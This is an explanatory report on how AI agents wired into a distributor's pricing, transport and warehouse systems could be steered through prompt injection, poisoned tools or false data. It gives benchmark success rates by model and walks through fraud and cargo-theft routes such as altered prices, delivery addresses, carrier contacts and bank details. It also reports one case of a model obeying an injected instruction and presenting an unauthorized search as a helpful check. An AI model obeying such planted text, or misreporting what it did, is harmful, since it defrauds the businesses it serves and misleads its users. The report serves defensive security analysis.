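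The point about logs applies however the attacker got in. At the distributor, the TMS would record that the agent's account assigned a carrier, which that account does many times a day. To connect that entry to the carrier-status service, an investigator would need the host's record of what the model had read.

In another of the guidance's scenarios, an agent sorts customer support requests and uses a scheduling component from an outside company. The organization gives the component broad access at startup and doesn't check each later request. An attacker who compromises the component can use account-management functions under the original authorization, then move to neighboring agents that handle billing and refunds. This attack depends more on the design of the permissions and less on the model.

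### False data and automatic decisions

Suppose the distributor allows only three fields from the carrier-status service to reach the agent: a shipment number, a status code from a fixed list and a time. The distributor also writes the tool definitions itself and replaces the service's error messages with its own. The attacker can then no longer supply sentences for the model to read, and so cannot give it instructions through the service.

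The attacker can still report that a shipment is delayed when it is on time. If the planners have told the agent to rebook late loads, the agent will look up the shipment and assign another carrier, following the distributor's instructions correctly but acting on false information. A transport system without a model would make the same change if it had a fixed rule for rebooking delayed loads and trusted the status feed.

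A false status gives the attacker much less control than steering, which could involve any of the six write tools and any inputs they accept. The attacker can choose which shipment to disrupt and when, but the distributor's own rules determine what happens next. The attacker can profit only by predicting those rules, for example by knowing that a particular carrier is always the second choice. This is an inference from how such systems work.

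False data can also pass from one agent to another. In the joint guidance's third relevant scenario, several agents divide up a task, and some start producing made-up results when the system is under strain. Later agents accept these results as true. The original cause is a malfunction, but an attacker who controlled an early agent could pass on false data in the same way.

In one attack tested by Birhan and colleagues, a tool returned fabricated validation results so that the agent would bypass a security check. This succeeded in 26.7% of trials across nine models. GPT-5.5 was never fooled in 15 trials and Claude Opus 4.7 was fooled once, while the small model Llama 3.2 was fooled in two-thirds of its trials. Unlike a security check, a false report of a plausible delivery delay gives the model no reason to be suspicious, and even a better model may have no way to detect it without a second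 source of information.

### The distributor's reach, connection by connection

The table repeats this calculation for each of the distributor's five connections. It shows how many write tools an attacker could use with the compromised connection's credential, then how many the attacker could use by steering the agent. The last column gives one possible result of false data.

| Compromised connection | Write tools through its credential | Write tools through steering | Possible result of false data |
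|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier-status service | 0 | Up to 6 | The agent rebooks a load that is on time |
| Email | 1 | Up to 6 | The agent changes a delivery stop after a forged customer request |
| TMS | At least 2 | Up to 6 | The agent releases an order for a pickup that nobody has booked |
| Pricing engine | At least 1 | Up to 6 | The agent emails a customer the wrong price |
| WMS | At least 2 | Up to 6 | The agent holds an order because stock appears to be missing |

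The entries in the credential column differ because each connection has different permissions, but those in the steering column are the same because one model reads text from all five connections. For an attacker trying to steer the model, the service with the fewest permissions is therefore as useful a starting point as the TMS. Attackers may prefer that service, since a company is likely to review a read-only service less carefully.

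An attacker could make changes through at most six tools, and the actual number could be closer to six or to zero depending on how often the model follows hostile text. The number of tools doesn't measure the damage, since one tool for changing prices may accept thousands of products. The agent's 11 read tools also help the attacker, who can have the agent look up an unknown shipment number or carrier code.

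### How often steering succeeds

Zhang and colleagues tested ten models with 12 types of attack and 65 ordinary tasks, such as finding national parks with hiking trails. They altered 304 working tools to produce 405 hostile ones. In each test, the attacker wanted the agent to disclose information or do something unrelated to the user's task, such as change a stored file. The researchers then inspected the workspace to see whether the agent had done so.

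The attacks succeeded 40.35% of the time on average. The least vulnerable model, Llama 3.1 8B, had a rate of 19.74%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest at 60.94%. The most effective attack, at 76.5%, used a tool that asked for an input it didn't need. That attack leaks information to the hostile server but doesn't make the agent use another tool. The rates for attacks that do are lower:

| How the instruction reached the model | Average success rate |
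|---|---|
| Hostile tool description | 20.21% |
| Honest tool that returned poisoned data | 20.00% |
| Tool result with a false error message | 39.21% |
| Tool result that impersonated the user | 45.69% |

On average, hostile instructions worked better in tool results than in tool descriptions, contrary to what Invariant Labs had suspected, but models differed sharply. GPT-5 followed instructions in tool descriptions 48.85% of the time and almost never obeyed a result that impersonated the user. GPT-4o mini followed instructions in descriptions only 2.62% of the time but obeyed results that impersonated the user 91.80% of the time. A company that tests its agent through only one of these channels could misjudge the agent's vulnerability to the other.

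Zhang and colleagues also found that more capable models tended to be more vulnerable, because following hostile instructions takes some skill with tools. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) describes a similar result from an earlier benchmark, MCPTox, which used 1,348 hostile cases based on 45 real MCP servers. More recent tests contradict this pattern for some companies' models.

In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) compromised one server connected to an AI agent and varied the number of other servers. The attack success rate rose from 47.8% with a single server to 58.4% with two, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five. In the five-server tests, the attack spread to other servers' operations 72.4% of the time. The 78.3% figure circulates widely, often misattributed to Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks.

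The distributor also has five connections, but the 78.3% figure doesn't measure its risk. Maloyan and Namiot tested three 2024 models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B) with servers that handled files, code, databases and chat messages. The upward trend is more useful than the final number because each additional server gives a steered agent more tools to misuse, but the trend comes from only four data points in one study.

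Shaikh and Montaruli ran the broadest recent test in July 2026. They combined 18 models with 11 frameworks and a version with no framework, and tried 45 attacks on each combination. The agent had access to a legitimate server with tools for files and web requests, a hostile server, and a folder containing a planted secret. An attack succeeded if the agent made a call that carried the secret or the attacker's address, read the planted file on the attacker's behalf, or contacted the attacker's server. Overall, 22.9% of attacks succeeded, and most of the variation came from the model.

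| Model | Successful attacks | Tests with a result | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models were far more resistant than its older ones. Mistral's newer model was less resistant, with a rate twice the 21.6% of its predecessor, Mistral Large 2, so a newer or more capable model is not always safer. The choice of framework mattered much less. Nine of the 12 configurations had rates between 23% and 26%, and the other three differed because of technical quirks rather than deliberate protection.

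The researchers confirmed that the secret reached the attacker's server in only 12.1% of these successes. The figure is low partly because many of the hostile tools in the test recorded the agent's call without sending anything. For the distributor, the agent's decision to make the call matters more, since a real TMS would carry out the call.

Birhan and colleagues (October 2026) report much higher figures. Their 25 attacks succeeded in 64.4% of 3,375 trials, with rates ranging from 44.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 81.6% for Grok 4.3. But some of these attacks don't depend on the model. One redirects network traffic to the attacker and succeeded every time against every model. The overall rate therefore measures how exposed the whole system is and overstates how often the models themselves followed hostile text.

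Two of the individual attacks are more relevant to steering. In one, a tool description changed the inputs the user had asked for, much as in the WhatsApp demonstration. This attack succeeded 66.7% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 100% against Gemini 3.1, but never against Opus 4.7. In the other, a file the agent read contained hostile instructions. Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every time, while GPT-5.5 followed the instructions in all 15 trials. Shaikh and Montaruli had measured a success rate of only 12.4% against GPT-5.5, so a model's score in one set of tests does not reliably predict its behavior in another.

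*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) reports that newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, called hostile tools less often than older models in three of five conditions that relied on misleading wording, with no change in the other two. Two attacks on weaknesses in the protocol still succeeded 94% and 100% of the time. Better judgment about language evidently offers little protection against attacks that don't depend on misleading wording.

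The best recent results come from Anthropic. The Decoder, citing the company's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5, reports that no attack succeeded against the model in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test from the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on the same external benchmark.

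The number of attempts matters because a planner's agent may look up hundreds of shipments a day, and a hostile service can vary its text each time. According to Anthropic figures reported by VentureBeat, a single attack on the older Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6%. If every attempt had carried the same independent risk, eight would have been enough to pass that level. The slower rise suggests that some attacks work quickly and others fail however often the attacker repeats them. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded.

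None of these tests used transport, pricing or warehouse tools. Most asked the agent to leak a secret or do something plainly unrelated to its task, which gives a model good reason to refuse. A hostile request to assign a carrier might be harder to recognize, because assigning carriers is part of the distributor's normal work. A test by the security company Reco comes closer to that situation, because its request resembled ordinary sales work. Reco placed an instruction in a customer record and told Anthropic's Fable to treat such text as data. The model still followed the instruction, searched for another company's sales information and presented the search to the user as a helpful check. This was a single example of an unauthorized read, with no success rate.

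## What an attacker could change in pricing and transport systems

If an attacker steals a credential or can steer the agent, the harm depends on what the pricing engine or transport management system (TMS) does with the attacker's changes and how soon someone notices them. No known public report describes such an attack through an agent, but pricing errors and freight thefts show what happens when the same kinds of records are wrong.

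### How a pricing engine sets a price

Suppose the plumbing distributor buys a brass valve for $40. Its pricing engine might set the selling price in five steps:

1. The engine reads the valve's cost, $40, from the purchasing records.
2. A pricing rule adds 50%, which gives $60.
3. A market data feed shows a competitor selling the same valve for $56. Another rule tells the engine to match lower prices, so it reduces the price to $56.
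4. The engine compares the result with a floor of cost plus 15% ($46) and a ceiling of $75. The price is between the two, so it stays at $56.
5. The engine publishes the price to the web store and the order system, and customers can now buy the valve for $56.

An attacker could change the finished price, change the rules that produce it, or supply false cost or competitor data.

### Changing a price, a rule or the data

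An attacker can change a finished price with one call to a tool like the distributor's. An accomplice could then order valves for $5 each, unless the engine also applies its minimum price to prices that users enter directly. This kind of interference is the quickest to notice because the price no longer matches what the rules produce. An engine that recalculates prices every night may correct the price automatically, though it might not if the attacker entered it as a fixed price.

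A changed pricing rule would probably last the longest. If an attacker extends a 20% discount to an accomplice's company, the engine will apply it to every later order from that company, and correcting individual prices won't stop it. A broader change, such as halving the markup on every product, would show up in sales reports much sooner. The distributor's agent can view pricing rules but not edit them, so the attacker would need a stolen credential with wider permissions or a connector with more tools.

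An attacker can change prices by supplying false data, without altering the pricing engine. If the market feed lists a competitor's price of $30 for the valve, the engine will lower its own price toward $30 but stop at the $46 floor. The distributor earns $10 less on each valve but still makes a profit. A false cost does more damage because the floor depends on it. If the purchasing records give the cost as $20, the rule sets the price at $30 and the floor falls to $23. The distributor then loses $10 on every valve, although the engine records a $10 profit.

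An agent with write access to the company's ERP software might be able to change the recorded cost that the pricing engine uses, depending on its permissions. Staff who inspect the engine would find only approved rules and an apparent profit, so false data may be the hardest kind of interference to trace. It stops affecting new prices when the engine recalculates them from correct data.

In *MCP Server Supply Chain Compromise*, FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, describes a similar risk, in which a compromised server gives agents false market prices that lead them to make bad trades. FINOS warns that such a compromise could go undetected for a long time and affect thousands of transactions, but reports no case of this happening.

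False market data has caused similar trouble by accident, according to sellers in the Amazon forum thread *Possible Pricing Error*. They complain that Amazon's data feed included incorrect shipping charges. One seller says their repricing software subtracted the extra shipping from the item's price, so £6 items sold for 67p, with more than 300 sales. These are the sellers' own accounts, but they describe how an automated rule can produce a bad price without anyone changing the rule.

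The order in which staff would notice these changes is inferred from how pricing engines work. How soon they notice may depend more on the size of a change than on its type. Sellers soon notice a £6 item selling for 67p, but the distributor might not notice a valve selling for $54 instead of $56.

### The penny sales of December 2014

On the evening of December 12, 2014, an error in RepricerExpress, a tool that automatically adjusts sellers' prices to keep them competitive, caused goods on Amazon's British site to go on sale for as little as one penny. According to Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014), the tool got into a self-reinforcing loop that drove prices down. The incident shows how quickly automated pricing can cause losses, even without an attacker.

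The problem lasted about an hour. ChannelX (2014), a trade publication for online sellers, reports that RepricerExpress had a fix in place by 8 p.m., by which time some sellers had made many hundreds of sales. The owner of the video game retailer Go2Games told Channel 4 News that his company had already shipped goods worth £10,990.78 (*Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch*, 2014).

Fortune estimates losses of up to $30,000 for individual businesses, while a merchant quoted in EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch* said he had lost stock worth £100,000. The Independent's *Amazon 1p glitch* put the potential total at hundreds of thousands of pounds.

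Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?* notes that RepricerExpress should never have set a price below the seller's minimum, but this safeguard failed. A price floor inside the pricing software may therefore fail along with the software.

Sellers who packed their own orders could cancel any that had not yet shipped, and Amazon said it would not penalize them for doing so. An attacker who changed many prices through an agent could likewise leave a company with shipped orders it could not cancel. But an attacker who wanted to profit for longer would probably avoid penny prices, since they attract attention quickly.

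### Stealing margins, customer terms and shipment details

An attacker can also profit from information without changing any records. The small logistics package listed on Socket includes a tool that returns a company's revenue, margins and cash flow. Shipwell (2026) describes an assistant that can search a customer's address book, saved locations and contracts. An attacker who steered the distributor's agent could have it email pricing rules and carrier rates to an outsider.

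A competitor who knew about the $46 floor could price the valve at $45, and the distributor's engine would not match it. A customer who learned that another buyer gets a larger discount could demand the same terms. A carrier that saw its rivals' rates could raise its own bid to just below theirs. The distributor could revise its rules afterward, but anyone who had seen its costs or its customers' terms would still know them. Ordinary business checks are also less useful against such leaks, because there is no wrong price or missing shipment for staff to notice.

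Thieves can use stolen shipment information to steal freight. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Manhattan prosecutors charged eight people over six alleged thefts between October 2025 and April 2026, involving nearly $5 million in goods. According to the charges, hackers gave the defendants details of winning bids for shipments, and the defendants then leased trucks, put the real carrier's name and registration number on them, and collected the goods.

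These are allegations, and the hackers used phishing rather than an AI agent. If the charges are correct, the thieves needed to know which carrier would collect a load and could then impersonate it without changing the booking. Read-only access to a TMS might give an attacker the same information.

### How a transport system books and pays for a load

Suppose the distributor needs to send a load of copper pipe to a builder. Its TMS must first choose a carrier, perhaps by following a routing guide. IBM's *Tendering Features* explains that these guides also help limit spending outside contracted rates.

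The system then sends the carrier a tender. *Tender Shipment* explains that Oracle's software sends some tenders automatically and leaves others to a planner. A shipper can also ask carriers for quotes. In the process SAP (2022) describes, carriers can change the price when they reply, and the shipper's system can accept a quote automatically.

When a carrier accepts, the system books the shipment. Oracle's *Accept Tender* says a user can also accept on a carrier's behalf, for instance if the carrier can't respond electronically. If a carrier declines, the system offers the load to the next carrier in order of cost, according to Oracle's *Decline Tender*. This continues until no carriers are left or the system reaches a limit on the number of offers.

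The TMS also stores delivery instructions, including stops and appointment times. In the last stage, settlement, the company checks and pays the carrier's bill.

Some companies already let agents do parts of this work. Alvys, which makes transport management software, offers an MCP server with write tools that customers can choose to enable. An agent can use them to create, accept or reject tenders, dispatch trips, change appointments and record payments. FreightWaves' *Project44 launches AI agent to automate freight procurement* describes an agent that compares a company's rates with the market and starts small bidding rounds on its own. False market rates could influence which carriers it chooses. The freight company GetTransport advises requiring explicit human confirmation for a booking tool because it commits money.

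An attacker could abuse the tendering process without creating any unusual records. If they could decline tenders on the carriers' behalf, each false refusal would pass the load to a more expensive carrier until it reached one that was paying the attacker. The pipe would still arrive on time, so the distributor might notice only the higher cost. Changing a routing guide, which Shipwell's connector allows, could redirect all later loads on a route, just as changing a pricing rule affects all later prices. Both attacks are inferred from the documentation.

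### Freight theft through hacked accounts

Criminals already profit from access to freight accounts. The FBI's *Cyber-Enabled Strategic Cargo Theft Surging* (2026) describes a method that thieves have used since at least 2024:

1. The thieves send a broker or carrier a link to a fake website. The victim downloads a file that gives them control of the computer.
2. They use the victim's accounts to post fake loads on load boards, which are online marketplaces for freight. When other carriers respond, the thieves try to infect their computers too.
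3. Posing as a hacked carrier, they accept real loads and hire drivers who may not know about the theft.
4. They change the destination. Accomplices then move the goods to another truck and sell them.

The security company Proofpoint observed nearly two dozen such campaigns over about two months in 2025. Proofpoint's *Remote access, real cargo* also cites a Reddit post about attackers who deleted a company's bookings, blocked alerts to its dispatcher, booked loads in its name and added their own device to the dispatcher's phone extension. This is a single post, but it mentions a link resembling one that Proofpoint found in the campaigns.

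The thieves in these cases used phishing, remote-control software and stolen accounts, and none of the attacks involved AI agents. The cases show that criminals want this kind of access and know how to profit from it, but they don't show how easily anyone could get it through an agent.

The best figures on losses come from CargoNet, a theft-tracking business owned by the insurance data company Verisk. Verisk's *Cargo Theft Losses Surge to Estimated $725 Million in 2025* (2026) reports a 60% rise in losses in the United States and Canada from 2024, even though the number of incidents hardly changed. The trend toward larger thefts has continued:

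| | January–September 2025 | January–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 2,755 | 2,072 |
| Average value of stolen goods, where known | $261,115 | $448,456 |

Estimated losses for those nine months of 2026 were $718.9 million, up 39% from a year earlier, according to Claims Journal's *Verisk* (2026). The average theft is a rough guide to what one successful false booking could be worth, although a few very large thefts raise the average. The distributor's copper pipe would be an attractive target, since copper accounted for 34 of the 63 metal thefts in the third quarter.

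These totals include ordinary thefts, such as stealing a parked trailer, so they overstate the recorded losses from hacked accounts. In the second quarter of 2026, CargoNet classified 158 of 677 incidents as fictitious pickups, in which thieves use deception to collect a load, and not all of those involved hacking.

ThaiCERT's *Cyberattacks Fuel Cargo Theft in the Logistics Industry, Causing Billions in Losses* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, gives a figure of $6.6 billion for cyber-enabled cargo theft in North America in 2025, about nine times CargoNet's estimate for all cargo theft. CargoNet's figures are based on reported incidents, so they may miss many thefts, but ThaiCERT doesn't explain the difference.

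### False carriers and contact details

An attacker could send a load to a thief by changing a carrier's record. Oracle's *Configuring Online Booking and Tendering* describes a primary contact for each carrier, who can receive tenders by email and reply through a link. If an attacker changed that email address, the thief would receive the tender and could accept it in the real carrier's name. The thief's truck would then arrive at the warehouse displaying the carrier's name that staff expected.

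Thieves have used a similar method outside the shipper's software. According to the FBI, they change a hacked carrier's contact details in the records of the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking companies in the United States. A broker who looks up the carrier's phone number in those records might call the thieves instead. The FBI says the thieves also update the carrier's insurance information so that it can accept types of loads it previously refused.

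Inventing a carrier would be harder if the distributor vets new carriers. But thieves have also bought reputable trucking companies, booked loads under their names and never delivered the goods. Verisk's *Cargo Theft Losses More Than Double to $304 Million in Q2* (2026) reports that this scheme became less common in the second quarter of 2026, while schemes using hacked email accounts continued at a steady rate.

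The distributor's agent can assign carriers but can't create them or edit their contact details. An attacker who manipulated the agent would therefore need to control a carrier already in the TMS. A stolen TMS credential might also allow changes to the carrier records.

### Changed delivery addresses

An attacker who can change a delivery address can steal a load without using a false carrier. The distributor chooses an honest trucking company and its driver collects the pipe. The attacker then changes the delivery stop, and the driver follows the new instructions and hands the load to a thief.

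Verisk (2026) warns that changing an address or contact after pickup can bypass controls that focus only on choosing the carrier. In January, CargoNet forecast that thieves would focus more on misdirecting loads already assigned to legitimate carriers (Carrier Management, 2026). In June 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged eight people with conspiracy over the alleged theft of at least $10 million in goods. *Eight Charged In International Cargo Theft Conspiracy* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) says that members of the group altered delivery addresses on shipping paperwork and removed tracking devices. These allegations do not involve changes made in a TMS.

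A thief may find the tool for changing a delivery stop the most useful of the distributor's transport tools. It doesn't require control of an approved carrier, and customers often have legitimate reasons to change an address. The thief would still need someone at the new location to receive the goods. If the agent could also record arrivals, as Alvys's tools allow, the thief could mark the load as delivered and delay the search for it.

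### Diverted freight payments

If an attacker changed a carrier's bank details, the distributor's payments could go to the attacker until the carrier asked about its unpaid bills. This wouldn't affect deliveries, so warehouse staff and customers would have no reason to notice.

None of the write tools that Alvys lists changes bank details. Its payment tools record payments from customers and to carriers rather than send money. An attacker could still mark a customer's unpaid bill as paid, or mark a carrier's bill as paid so that the carrier never receives the money. Changing bank details would require access to the system that stores them, which may be the company's ERP software. Microsoft's general-purpose tools could conceivably make the change if the agent's security role allowed it.

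Freight thieves are interested in payments. For Proofpoint's *Beyond the breach*, researchers let a cargo theft group break into a decoy computer in February 2026, then watched for more than a month. About three days after getting in, an attacker opened PayPal in the user's browser. The group later ran scripts to find signs that the user had access to banks, accounting services, fuel cards and load boards. The decoy didn't belong to a trucking company, so the experiment shows what the thieves were looking for but not whether they could have diverted a freight payment.

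### Canceled bookings

An attacker who wants to disrupt the distributor's business rather than steal from it could cancel its bookings. This would leave goods waiting at the warehouse, and replacement trucks might cost more at short notice. The hackers in the Reddit post deleted bookings, apparently as part of a plan to use the carrier's name for other loads.

An agent could also cancel freight without an attacker's involvement. SupplyChainBrain's *Managing Vendor AI Agent Risk in the Supply Chain*, an article by a security company executive, describes a hypothetical case in which corrupted port data causes an agent to cancel freight routes and lock warehouse queues. It gives no real example.

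### Checks and reversibility

Staff can usually correct a record in a few minutes, but the correction may not undo what the wrong record has already caused. They need to catch the change before goods leave the warehouse, a driver unloads them or a bank sends money. The table lists the call each action requires, a check that might stop it and whether the company could reverse it. The tools vary between products, and the checks are ordinary business practices that a company may or may not follow.

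| Action | Tool call needed | Check that might stop it | Can the company reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a price | Change a price | Compare the price with the rules and recent sales | Yes, but not for orders already shipped |
| Change a pricing rule | Edit a rule or discount group | Have a second person approve rule changes | Yes, but staff must also find and correct the affected prices |
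| Supply false cost or competitor data | Update a cost record, or none if the attacker controls the feed | Compare costs with supplier invoices and competitor prices with another source | Yes, but not for orders already shipped |
| Read margins, customer terms or shipment details | View rules, prices, orders or shipments | Review unusual searches and outgoing email | No |
| Decline a tender falsely | Reject a tender | Ask the carrier why it refused | Usually, until another carrier collects the load |
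| Assign a thief's carrier | Assign a carrier | Confirm the booking independently and check the driver's identity | Until the truck leaves |
| Change a carrier's contact details | Update a carrier record | Call a number obtained before the change | Yes, but not for loads already stolen |
| Change a delivery address | Change a delivery stop | Have the carrier confirm the new address with the customer | Until the driver unloads |
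| Cancel a booking | Cancel or delete a booking | Ask a planner to confirm the cancellation | Usually, by rebooking, but possibly late or at a higher price |
| Change bank details | Update a supplier's payment record | Call the carrier before sending money to the new account | Only if the bank can stop or recover the payment |
| Record a false payment or delivery | Record a payment or arrival | Compare it with the bank statement or the customer's receipt | Yes, but the delay may help a thief escape |

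A check fails if it relies on information the attacker has changed. Warehouse staff who compare a driver's paperwork with a false booking will see that they match. The FBI therefore advises companies to verify shipment requests and pickups through a separate channel before releasing a load. It also recommends photographing drivers, licenses and license plates, though this helps more with investigating a theft than preventing one.

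Calling the carrier is a good separate check on a changed TMS record, because an attacker who controls the agent's connection probably doesn't control the carrier's phones. The check would be less reliable against the hackers in the Reddit post, who had added their own device to the dispatcher's extension and might have answered the call.

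## What an attacker could change in warehouse automation

An automated warehouse can move goods based on a wrong record without human involvement. But several layers of software and equipment separate the record from the motors, and each layer checks something different. The harm an attacker could do depends largely on which layer the AI agent can write to. There is no known attack through an agent to study, so the evidence comes from manufacturers' documentation, safety rules and outages with other causes.

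### From an order to a moving carton

Suppose a builder orders a carton of brass valves from the plumbing distributor. The distributor keeps the valves in an automated rack, where a crane fetches cartons and places them on a conveyor to the packing area. The order passes down through the layers like this:

1. The WMS accepts the order from the distributor's business software, a member of staff or an agent. It typically checks that the account has permission and that its own records show enough stock. It then creates a task to bring a particular carton from its storage bin to packing.
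2. A warehouse execution system, if the distributor has one, accepts the task and decides when to do it. Mecalux's *WES vs. WCS* (2025) explains that this software sets priorities according to what is available at that moment and rearranges the work when something unexpected happens.
3. The warehouse control system accepts the task and splits it into stages, such as bin to conveyor and conveyor to packing. It checks whether the route has room and whether the equipment works. SAP's *Integrating a Material Flow System* describes software that holds back tasks when a stretch of conveyor is full or when a machine reports a fault.
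4. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer next to the machinery, accepts a short message for each stage. It reads switches and light barriers, then turns motors on and off to move the carton. At the next checkpoint a scanner identifies the carton. If the scan fails, the carton should go to an area where a worker can sort out the problem.
5. The safety circuits don't need orders from the layers above. They respond to signals from gates, emergency stop buttons and similar devices, and they stop the machine if a person could be in danger.

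Not every warehouse has all these layers. SAP's software sends messages directly to the PLCs, with no separate control system in between.

The PLC's narrow job also limits what an attacker can change. According to SAP's *Structure of the MFS*, the PLC handles the steps between two checkpoints. A message from the warehouse software therefore specifies where a carton should go next, and normally cannot set a motor's speed or make the crane ignore a sensor. *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (2026) describes a PLC's task during operation as largely fixed, because engineers write its program beforehand.

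These checks establish whether the warehouse can move the carton, but they don't verify that the order should ship. If an attacker releases an order that the distributor had put on hold, the crane will still fetch the right carton, the scanner will confirm it and the conveyor will deliver it to packing.

### Where an agent enters

Foojay's *Building an Agentic Warehouse Management System* (2026), a series by the developer Ricardo Mello, describes an agent that decides when a warehouse needs more stock. The agent is a demonstration with published code, not a commercial product. The warehouse stores goods for other companies, and the agent can ask those companies to send more.

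In the series' example, a warehouse has 600 units of a product left and has been shipping 300 a day, so it has two days of stock. A new delivery takes seven days, so a system following a fixed rule would request more immediately. The agent can check older sales records and may find that the recent sales came from a promotion that has ended. If normal sales are 50 units a day, the stock will last 12 days and the request can wait.

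The agent starts work after the WMS has recorded an outgoing shipment, and it divides the job into tasks:

1. It reads the stock level and recent movements.
2. It retrieves the owner's policies, such as a minimum order of 500 units.
3. It decides whether the warehouse needs more stock.
4. If so, it creates a replenishment request and drafts an email to the owner.

Mello gives each task only the tools it needs. The agent can't create a request while it is reading stock records, and it has no tools while it makes the decision. Ordinary code validates the request, which then waits for review. The agent's tool for drafting the email can't send it.

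The design restricts tools more tightly than text. The owners write their policies in ordinary language, and Mello passes the results of each task to later tasks. A hostile sentence in a policy could therefore reach the model when it makes its decision, and again when it has access to the tool that creates requests. An attacker could also falsify the stock movements, so that the agent reasons correctly from false data. Either attack would at first cause only an unnecessary or missing request, without moving any machines.

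*Multi-Agent Warehouse AI Command Layer Enables Operational Excellence and Supply Chain Intelligence*, a design published by NVIDIA, gives agents a wider role. They sit above the WMS and ERP software and use MCP to call tools. One agent manages forklifts, mobile robots and conveyors. Another manages tasks and staffing and "executes fixes" for bottlenecks. The design includes role-based permissions and filters for hostile requests, but it doesn't specify whether managing a conveyor means scheduling its maintenance or sending it commands, a difference that matters a great deal for safety.

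### False stock records and wrong shipments

An attacker needs only write access to the WMS to falsify stock records or ship the wrong goods. The distributor's agent has two tools an attacker could use for this, one for adjusting a stock count and one for holding or releasing an order.

If the attacker reduces the recorded stock of valves from 500 to zero, the distributor may stop selling valves it has and buy more that it doesn't need. If the attacker raises the count, the distributor may promise customers valves it doesn't have and fail to order more. Software that reorders stock automatically would act on either false count without receiving any hostile instructions.

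An attacker could use the same tool to hide a theft. Suppose an accomplice takes 40 cartons of copper fittings and the attacker lowers the recorded stock by 40. The next physical count will match the record. To find the loss, staff would have to compare purchases with shipments and notice an adjustment that neither explains.

An attacker could use the tool for releasing held orders to steal goods. Companies hold orders for reasons such as a suspicious address or an unpaid bill. The attacker would first need a fraudulent order in the system, which anyone with a customer account might be able to place. If the company held that order, the attacker would have the agent release it, and the warehouse would pack and ship it like any other.

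Staff who notice in time can recount the shelf or put the order back on hold before the truck leaves.

### Congestion and stoppage

An attacker would need to create many bad tasks to slow the warehouse down. Suppose the distributor's conveyor can carry 600 cartons an hour, and the attacker gets the agent to release 3,000 cartons' worth of orders due to ship later in the week. The control system's capacity limits keep the cartons from piling up on the conveyor, but the extra work will still take five hours. A builder who needs a part that afternoon will have to wait unless the software puts urgent orders first.

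A simpler attack would be to have the agent put every open order on hold. The machinery would still work but would have nothing to do. Staff could release the orders once they understood what had happened, but trucks might already have left without their loads.

An attacker could also disrupt the warehouse by falsifying the recorded locations of goods. SAP lists an occupied storage bin and an unknown load among the problems that must not block the flow of goods in an automated warehouse. A few such errors are routine, but if the attacker falsified hundreds of locations, the crane would make wasted trips and workers would have to investigate each mismatch. The distributor's agent can't change locations, so the attacker would need a connector with broader permissions or a stolen WMS credential.

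All of these attacks are inferred from how the software works. Their main weakness is the volume they require, since a planner's agent doesn't normally release hundreds of orders in a few minutes. An hourly limit on changes would slow the attacks, though it would have to allow for busy days.

### Unsafe movement

An attacker normally needs access to systems below the WMS to make a machine injure someone. A WMS task can send a crane to the wrong bin, but the crane will travel there as usual, with its protections in place.

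Suppose a worker opens a gate and enters the crane's aisle to free a jammed carton. The attacker then releases an order that sends the crane into the same aisle. The task reaches the PLC, but a switch on the gate has already triggered a stop command, so the crane stays still. The stop depends on the gate, not the order, so it would work equally well if a planner had released the order by mistake.

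The European Union's Machinery Regulation sets requirements for such protections. A gate with an interlock must prevent dangerous movement until someone closes it, and must give a stop command whenever it is open. If a person could reach the machine before it stops, the gate must also stay locked until the danger has passed. Emergency stops must work at all times and in every operating mode, and releasing the button must not restart the machine. If part of a protective device fails, the machine must stop or refuse to start.

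The regulation also requires that connecting a remote device to a machine not create a hazard. Where the risks make it appropriate, control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create hazards. Manufacturers must comply by January 20, 2027, according to Phoenix Contact's *Safety meets Cybersecurity*. Warehouse machines installed before then may not meet the new security requirements.

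Safety equipment is harder to attack when it is separate from the control system. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency, describes the safety systems in chemical plants, refineries and nuclear facilities. Engineers traditionally kept these physically separate from the controls and unconnected to them, but some newer designs let the two communicate, and some combine them in one device. Warehouse safety circuits are usually simpler, but the same reasoning applies. An attacker who takes over a PLC can't use it to disable a gate switch that stops the motor through separate wiring, but might be able to disable one that relies on a safety program running on the same PLC.

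Connecting an agent directly to control software would remove some of this protection. At present, an attacker who steers the distributor's agent can only make it send requests that the WMS can process. If the agent also had a tool for changing crane speeds or overriding a sensor, the attacker could try to make the agent use it, bypassing the WMS and its limited set of tasks. Independent safety circuits would still work, but the distributor would be relying on them to stop an attack, when their main purpose is to catch faults and human mistakes.

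*Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) includes tool calls that trigger physical movement among the points designers need to protect. It also explains why attack-detection software may be too slow. A protective relay in an electricity grid can work on a 4-millisecond cycle, whereas one method for detecting fake recordings needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal. The case study is a power grid, and warehouse machines may allow more time. Still, nobody could review a fast controller's commands one by one, so a company that wants human approval has to require it earlier, for the task or the change in settings.

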